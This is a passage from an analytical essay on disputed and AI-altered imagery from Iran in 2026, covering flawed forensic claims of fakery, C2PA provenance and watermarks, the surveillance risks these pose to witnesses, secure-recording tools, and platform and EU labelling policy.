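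Kouchari answered by posting his original and edited versions side by side. The same three people appeared in the same positions in both, although he had heavily processed the published versions. Such editing can include AI filters that confuse detectors. He wrote that he did not expect even the raw files to convince his accusers, and he later deleted the post.

The best evidence came from another photographer, Hamid Vakili, who photographed the same scene seconds later from a different position. A forger would have had to invent two consistent views of the square. Demir's opinion of the heatmaps is weaker evidence because it is a judgement by eye, and that kind of judgement probably misled the Force over Borhan Street.

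People had some reason to doubt agency photographs. That same month, Baig and Kietzmann (2026) reported in *Fact check* that another photo agency, SalamPix, had supplied AI-generated pictures from Iran to international newsrooms, including their own newsroom at DW. Readers who knew of such failures could reasonably ask for proof, but the heatmaps did not provide any.

### Error level analysis on a screenshot

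On 9 March *The New York Times* published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would be the new supreme leader. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute said the photograph was fabricated and posted the results of an error level analysis. The thread received more than 600,000 views, according to X, and screenshots of it spread among Iranians abroad.

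Error level analysis relies on JPEG compression, which discards some fine detail each time a picture is saved. Repeated saves at the same setting discard less and less. The analyst saves the picture again at a known quality and maps how much each area changes. An object pasted in from another file may have been saved a different number of times, and so may change by a different amount. Sharp edges and busy textures also change more than plain sky, even in an untouched photograph, so a bright patch on the map is only a reason to look more closely.

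Craig Silverman, a journalist who covers digital deception, found that the account had tested a screenshot of an Instagram post rather than the newspaper's file. Parts of the app were still visible around the photograph. A screenshot saves everything on the display as a new file, so the photograph and the app's buttons then share the same history of saves. The map of that file mostly shows edges, textures and the remains of Instagram's compression. Error level analysis was also the wrong method for testing the accusation, because an image generated entirely by AI has no pasted part and may appear as uniform as a real photograph.

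The account also published a "normal map" of the screenshot as decisive evidence. In 3D graphics, a normal map records which way each point of a surface faces, so that a computer can light a flat wall as if it were rough brick. Applied to a photograph, the process turns changes in brightness into coloured patterns, which don't show where the picture came from. Silverman calls such displays "forensic cosplay".

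*The New York Times* replied that the analysis misrepresented ordinary compression. By then, anlen and Alimardani write, the belief that the picture was fake had taken hold in the diaspora. Their evidence is the number of times people saw the thread, which doesn't show how many believed the claim.

These displays are harder to answer than the bare claim "this is AI", because a reader has to know what a true heatmap looks like to reject a false one. Under WITNESS's own TRIED criteria, detection tools should show where they found manipulation. A journalist can check such a display only if it comes with the name of the tool and the file it analysed, since a forger can copy its look.

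### Eight women and a retouched collage

On 21 April 2026, hours before talks between the United States and Iran, President Trump shared a collage of eight women's faces and asked Iran's leaders to release them. The collage came from Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel activist, who claimed that Iran was about to hang the women. The White House and the State Department's Persian-language account repeated the message. Iran's judiciary called it fake news and said that some of the women were already free and that the others faced prison at most.

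Alimardani (2026) explains in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* that all eight are real people whom rights groups had documented, although at one point she counts only six as verified. The photographs were also real, but someone had retouched them, probably with AI. They had stylised black backgrounds and the smooth skin typical of beauty filters. Alimardani infers the retouching from what is visible in the pictures and does not cite a forensic test.

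She distinguishes AI enhancement, which alters a photograph of a real person, from AI generation, which produces a picture from a text prompt and may show someone who doesn't exist. A detection tool may flag both, because enhancement software can redraw skin, hair or background with the same kind of model that generates whole images. The flag shows only that AI was used. To find out whether the picture shows a real woman in prison, an investigator needs the original photograph, confirmation from her family or a court record.

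Enhancement can also damage evidence by smoothing away an injury or inventing a detail, as it did when it merged the two officers in the December still. It is becoming harder to avoid because ordinary photo editors now include AI retouching.

According to records that Alimardani gathered, one of the eight, Bita Hemmati, had a confirmed death sentence. Mahboubeh Shabani was awaiting a verdict on a capital charge after she used her motorcycle to carry wounded protesters. Two others were girls of 15 and 16 when security forces took them. Two women were out on bail, one had disappeared during the protests, and rights groups had had no news of the last since her arrest. Trump's post was therefore wrong to present all eight as facing execution, and the judiciary was wrong to say that none of them did. A day later Trump announced that Iran had cancelled the executions at his request, and that it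 would free four of the women and jail four for a month. Alimardani found no court filing, reporter or rights group to support those numbers.

She argues that the retouching made real cases look manufactured and so helped the judiciary dismiss them. But the part of the judiciary's statement that she quotes disputes the executions and does not mention the photographs. The false claim about eight hangings was easier for the judiciary to dispute. The retouching mattered more afterward, when Iran's embassy in South Africa posted eight AI-generated portraits of women, with a caption that said they too would die the next day and thanked ChatGPT. The joke works only if viewers no longer distinguish retouched photographs of real prisoners from images of invented ones.

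A video from earlier in the year is a clearer example of the judiciary exploiting a fake. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster based abroad, shared an AI-generated clip of political prisoners on their way to a military base to serve as human shields. The judiciary correctly called the clip fake, then used it to dismiss reports of mistreatment in Iran's prisons more generally.

### Who gains from doubt

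In January Alimardani presented doubt mainly as a weapon of the Iranian state. By July, Alimardani and Rigot were arguing that an accusation of fakery "has no fixed political target". The March cases make that change necessary, because opponents of the government were rejecting real photographs that the government was trying to get people to believe. A state's past lies can also lead people to disbelieve it when it tells the truth. Alimardani and Rigot write that in June 2025 some Iranians assumed their government was inventing civilian deaths, until they saw the effects of the strikes for themselves.

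The two positions are compatible, because anyone can cast doubt on footage but some parties benefit more than others. In most of these cases, the doubt benefited whoever was accused of the killing. Iran's government was accused in January, and the United States and Israel were accused after the strikes on Minab and Niloofar Square. The picture of the crowds is an exception, since it concerned support for a new leader.

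How long doubt about footage lasts depends on who controls the place where the evidence is. Iran's government wanted the world to see Minab, so photographers could reach the graves, and foreign investigators had pictures to compare with satellite images. But it tried to hide the January killings. Guards searched phones at checkpoints and arrested people who had protest footage. A woman in Tehran who watched cleaners wash blood off her street had not dared to take a picture. The earlier claim holds up well in a narrower form, which is that a state benefits most from doubt when it can also keep witnesses from recording. Iran already had that power through its police and its control of the network before it had generative AI.

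It is harder to establish how much AI has added. None of these studies measures how many people changed their minds because of a false accusation. Alimardani writes that audiences respond to the confusion by withdrawing, but her example is one reply on X, from someone who had watched authentic footage of Iranian casualties and now questioned everything. The researchers also chose these cases because the disputes were striking, so they can't show how often people reject real footage.

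The fullest rebuttal to those who deny the January deaths has come more from victims' names than from images. By late April the Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group, had confirmed more than 6,700 deaths and was investigating another 11,744 cases. Reports based on hospital sources had put the toll at about 30,000, and the government's defenders used the gap to call all the figures lies. The agency has since compiled a 1,350-page record naming victims of the crackdown.

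## Provenance and safe recording: the proposals of July 2025 to November 2026

Few Iranians could film the January killings safely, and even fewer could get their footage out of the country. Alimardani and her colleagues want files to carry trustworthy information about their origin and want witnesses to have safer ways to record and send them. These aims can conflict, because information that helps prove a video is real can also help the police find the person who filmed it.

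### How C2PA works

Microsoft, Adobe, Google, the BBC and other technology and media companies developed C2PA. WITNESS joined early because the standard could become the default way to establish authenticity online, according to its paper *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025).

A camera or app that supports C2PA first collects statements about a file, such as its creation time, the device used, and whether AI was involved. It then computes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash. It puts the statements and the hash into a record called a manifest and signs it with a secret key. A certificate in the manifest identifies the signer, which is usually the company behind the camera or software rather than the person using it.

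When someone crops the picture in compatible software, the program adds a new signed manifest that describes the crop and contains a new hash. It also keeps the earlier manifest, so the file builds up a chain of signed steps.

To check the file, a viewer's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the latest manifest. It also checks the signature and whether the certificate comes from a source it trusts. If everything matches, nobody has altered the file since the last signature. The scene may still be false, since a camera will sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-made image.

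Manifests are easily lost. Many platforms discard them when they process an upload, and the picture looks the same without one. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes a North American newsroom whose own software removed them. The program that took in photographs stripped the manifests until the vendor fixed it, and then the publishing system removed them.

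Experts disagree about how soon people should rely on the C2PA standard. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) stresses early and widespread adoption in its guidance. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), security researchers call C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence.

### How watermarks differ

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Google's SynthID, for example, changes an image in ways that people can't see but matching software can recognise. A watermark can therefore survive compression that would remove a manifest. But it usually carries much less information, and a forger can try to damage it or use a generator that doesn't add one.

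Two pictures of the US senator Mitch McConnell from July 2026 show that a watermark can expose a fake, but the lack of one doesn't prove that a picture is real. Detection tools exposed a fake picture of him on life support because it carried an invisible watermark. A few days later his office released a real photograph. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that some tools found no trace of AI in it and others gave a low probability that AI was used, but none could prove it was genuine. A signed record from the camera could have provided better evidence.

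Developers can combine the two methods by putting an identifier in the watermark that links to a copy of the manifest stored online. People can then recover the record after a platform strips it, but the online store also becomes a collection that someone could search to find people.

### An imagined clip from Tehran

Suppose a woman in Tehran films security forces firing on a crowd. Her phone stores the time, its own model and, if location is on, her coordinates. If the phone supports C2PA, it may also sign the file. At this point the clip is most useful as evidence but also most dangerous to her, because a guard at a checkpoint can find it just by opening her camera roll.

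She sends the clip through a messaging app, which compresses it, lowering the picture and sound quality, and removes the manifest and coordinates. Losing that metadata gives her some protection, although the view may still reveal which window she filmed from. If she had sent the clip as a document, many apps would have delivered the original file with its coordinates intact.

A journalist abroad receives the compressed copy and has to match the buildings to other pictures of the street. If the intact file had arrived, the journalist might have checked its credentials on a public website. But McCollum (2026) explains in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* that such a site receives the whole file, its metadata, the visitor's internet address and the time of the check. The newsroom can sign the version it publishes, but its signature covers only what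 happened to the file after it arrived.

ProofMode, an app that WITNESS helped the Guardian Project develop, would have given the woman another option. It can hash and sign a video offline, and send its metadata by text message to help establish when the video existed. A newsroom that later obtained the original could check it against that hash, but it could not check the compressed copy this way, because compression changes the hash. A text message also passes through an Iranian phone company, and in January the authorities cut phone networks as well as the internet.

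### Recording how, but not who

In July 2025, Alimardani and Gregory argued that provenance tools should record how people and AI contributed to a video, but should never tie it to an individual's identity. They accepted that names might help catch malicious users, but thought the greater danger was that a government could use those names to find dissidents and satirists.

WITNESS had examined the problem in *Ticks or It Didn't Happen* (2019), based on 21 interviews with developers, lawyers, human-rights practitioners and others. One of its examples is Reality Winner, whom US authorities arrested in 2017 on suspicion of leaking a document about Russian interference in the 2016 election. Tiny yellow dots, which many colour printers add to every page to identify the machine, helped investigators trace the leak to her. A signature on a video could expose its maker in the same way. Human-rights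 advocates in Yemen who used Tella, an app for documenting abuses, feared this so much that they turned off its metadata completely.

One objection to leaving out the name is that an anonymous record is weaker evidence, because a court may want to ask the person who filmed a shooting what happened before the recording began. In response, WITNESS's report cites eyeWitness to Atrocities, whose app records when and where someone filmed but does not require a name. The organisation can show a court that nobody has altered the file since. Its legal adviser compared such recordings with security-camera footage, which courts accept without asking who switched the camera on.

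In 2018 a military tribunal in the Democratic Republic of the Congo convicted two commanders of crimes against humanity after seeing footage verified with the app. It was the country's first trial to use video evidence. But the footage came from organised investigative missions, so the case does not show how a court would treat a clip from an unknown bystander. This kind of verification is convincing on whether a file is intact and where it came from, but it does not replace a witness who can explain what the camera did not record.

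### When missing credentials look suspicious

WITNESS also warned in 2019 of a "ratchet effect". As more people add proof to their footage, audiences may come to expect it from everyone, including people for whom providing it is too dangerous. The actor Johnny Depp's lawyer had already attacked photographs in his divorce case because they contained no metadata.

By 2026 the problem also affected professional photographers. Schellmann and Kshirsagar report that photographers sent into hostile places carry cameras without C2PA because the metadata could reveal where they are. As a result, pictures from some of the most dangerous assignments look the least verified.

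WITNESS replies that credentials should be one signal among several, and that people should be free to omit them without penalty. That is the right rule, but the standard cannot enforce it. A platform can avoid labelling unsigned footage as suspicious, and a court can refuse to treat missing credentials as a sign of forgery, but neither can stop an audience from assuming the footage is fake. This objection therefore remains the hardest for WITNESS to answer.

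### The 2026 study of C2PA and surveillance

WITNESS launched *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* in Geneva on 8 July 2026. Jacobo Castellanos, who manages the organisation's work on AI infrastructure and governance, was its main author. He uses seven invented scenarios to show how provenance could expose people, and Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several of them at length.

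In one example, a documentary filmmaker uses C2PA software because her foreign distributors require it. She entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. By default, the program attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting to turn this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened. Late in production, she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are organising without official recognition. She tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file contains her name.

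The story involves no hacking, and the filmmaker has not used AI. C2PA does not require her name; an optional identity extension adds it. The rule Alimardani and Gregory proposed would prevent this outcome if developers followed it in their default settings.

Another scenario is harder to prevent. A human-rights organisation leaves its name off footage from a conflict zone to protect its staff, but publishes signed videos under its own name in safer places. All its files carry the signature of the same recording tool, which few others in the region use. A government compares the conflict footage with the public archive and works out who filmed it. Times, locations and device details collected over months of work can expose a photographer in a similar way.

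Security researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, found evidence for this risk. McCollum, who compared their study with Castellanos's, reports that even when every photograph had a new certificate, the versions of the editing software and the order of the edits could still link pictures to the same device. Tools must therefore leave out names and also limit the other details they record.

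Castellanos warns that provenance records allow long-term profiling. However, the Maryland researchers found that a signed file can stop validating within a year even if nobody changes it, and McCollum also suggests that this limits how far back anyone could build a reliable automated profile. This probably gives little protection, because an investigator can still read a location in a record whose signature no longer validates. The loss of validation may do more harm to a witness who needs the record in court years later than to the investigator.

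Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, explains that a signer can create a certificate without a real name and publish it on a known website, so that others can recognise the signature. But such a certificate cannot prove, for example, that the signer belongs to a press association. The methods that protect privacy best require changes to the C2PA standard or further processing of the signed file.

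### Protecting the witness first

In July 2026, Alimardani and Rigot put the witness's safety ahead of technical proof. They argue that labelling fakes after they spread can never catch up, and would rather protect people and their evidence before anyone can call the footage fake.

The proposals include using apps such as ProofMode and Tella, which let witnesses encrypt recordings and control the identifying data attached to them. Tella can also hide files and delete them quickly in an emergency. But WITNESS acknowledged in 2019 that a determined search could find a disguised app, and having one on a phone may arouse suspicion.

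They suggest the messaging apps Briar and Delta Chat for sending recordings during a shutdown. Briar can pass messages between nearby phones over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, so a clip could travel from person to person until somebody reaches a working connection. Delta Chat normally uses mail servers, so it needs some kind of network. They favour storing recordings in archives that keep copies in several places, such as the Syrian Archive of war crimes, so that a seized server or a deleted account does not destroy the only record.

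They only then turn to what they call layered trust signals. Cameras and editing programs should add provenance by default, and platforms should preserve it. Labels should describe what AI did to a file instead of treating any use of AI as proof of fakery. This distinction matters for pictures like the retouched collage of Iranian prisoners. Platforms should also avoid overstating what detection can do.

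The call for provenance by default can be reconciled with WITNESS's earlier insistence on choice if the default covers only how someone made the file, users can easily switch it off, and identity stays out unless the user adds it. These conditions matter because a bad default exposed the filmmaker. Wide adoption would also make anonymity safer, because a tool's signature reveals little when millions of people use it.

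### Satellite links to ordinary phones

Encrypted footage still has to leave the country. In *Iran Wields Wartime Internet Access as a Political Tool*, Alimardani (2026) describes the government offering people internet access in return for amplifying its message. A connection outside state control would give people less reason to accept that offer.

Some Iranians used Starlink satellite terminals during the January shutdown, but WITNESS cites reports that the government disrupted them with military-grade jamming equipment. In *Civil society coalition launches campaign calling for direct-to-cell satellite connectivity*, WITNESS adds that terminals cost more than $1,000 and that people have to smuggle them in. Direct-to-cell satellites act as mobile phone towers and connect to ordinary phones. The coalition expects the technology to work with most phones made after 2020.

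Alimardani told The Independent that she and others had sent the proposal to the US government and other policymakers. Satellite companies usually provide such services through local phone companies, which the Iranian state can control. To bypass them, a company would have to buy rights to radio frequencies covering the country, and it is unclear who would pay.

In *Direct-to-cell offers Iranians future hope, not a fix today*, Saremifar and Ahmadian (2026) say direct-to-cell could one day bypass part of the blockade but is not yet practical. It would remove the need for a costly terminal, which would help people in poorer areas. It would not end jamming, because the phone would still depend on a radio signal. For now, storing footage safely offline is more dependable.

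### What Meta, X and the European Union did

The Oversight Board examined Meta's approach in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). During the June 2025 war, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-made video of destruction in Haifa. The video received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, and Meta's software sent it to outside fact-checkers the same day, but nobody reviewed it.

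Meta could automatically add its basic AI label only to still images, using metadata from the program that made them. For video, it relied on uploaders to disclose their use of AI. Only its in-house policy teams could apply the stronger "High Risk AI" label. On 10 March 2026 the Board ruled that the video should have had that label. After the Board asked about the page, Meta disabled three accounts behind it, which removed the page and the video.

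The Board recommended that Meta adopt separate rules for AI-generated content and use the high-risk labels much more often. It asked Meta to add Content Credentials and invisible watermarks to the output of its own AI tools, make credentials visible to users and invest in better detection. It also wanted Meta to look for dangerous falsehoods during a crisis without waiting for outside partners to report them. In WITNESS's response, Alimardani called provenance, consistent labels and investment in detection "baseline obligations". WITNESS also noted that Meta had failed to act meaningfully on an earlier decision.

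Meta had 60 days to respond and could reject the recommendations. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, the Oversight Board later argued that companies that supply both AI tools and platforms should help slow the flow of deceptive wartime content, because their pursuit of engagement helps sustain it.

X has a rule on undisclosed AI videos of war. One objection to such rules is that the worst offenders will not disclose anything. The Haifa case supports this objection, since a page pretending to be a news outlet had every reason not to disclose its use of AI. Users can also strip the metadata from AI images before posting them, as the Oversight Board acknowledged.

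WITNESS does not expect marking to stop determined forgers, and Alimardani and Gregory present provenance and detection as complementary. Their position holds as long as platforms pay for both. Marking still helps expose fakes by careless users, including those who left Google's watermark on fake videos of missile strikes on Tel Aviv. Honest photographers can also benefit from a signed record even if forgers don't mark their work.

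Marking is now a legal duty in the European Union, where the AI Act's transparency rules began to apply at the start of August 2026, according to Marks & Clerk's *When AI transparency tools might endanger human rights*. WITNESS helped prepare the related code of practice, according to Techdirt, and generally supports such rules. Castellanos's study calls provenance increasingly necessary but warns that a well-meaning regulator could require C2PA without understanding its effect on privacy. A government could also order journalists to register their identity before they receive credentials, and C2PA would need no changes to support this. The European label is meant to show whether AI helped make something, which does not require the maker's name. The risk comes from how companies comply and what other governments might add to the requirements.

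### A right to reality

In *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* (25 November 2026), Castellanos and Santos asked whether existing human rights are enough to protect people's shared ability to establish what happened. Privacy and freedom of expression mostly protect individuals, but a flood of fabricated evidence can harm a whole society without an identifiable victim.

They suggest five protections. People should be able to learn how content was made and have a say in how authenticity systems are run. People should also be protected from having their authentic evidence dismissed as fake, from impersonation, and from large-scale deception, such as faked public consensus.

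Castellanos and Santos also say the right should not reveal who made a file, place new burdens of proof on vulnerable people, or give any government or company the power to define what is real. They would judge states and companies on taking reasonable steps, because no marking or detection system can guarantee results.

The right to have evidence believed is the most difficult part, because enforcing it would first require someone to decide which evidence is authentic, and the two writers rightly refuse to give governments or companies that power. Courts and platforms could instead agree not to treat missing credentials as evidence of forgery, a narrower duty that would be easier to apply. This would protect photographers who leave C2PA off for safety, without requiring anyone to certify that their pictures are true.

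Castellanos and Santos take seriously the concern that a new right could dilute existing ones, and they do not insist on creating one. Their idea could instead become guidance on applying current law. WITNESS plans to examine where existing rights fall short before deciding what form the idea should take.
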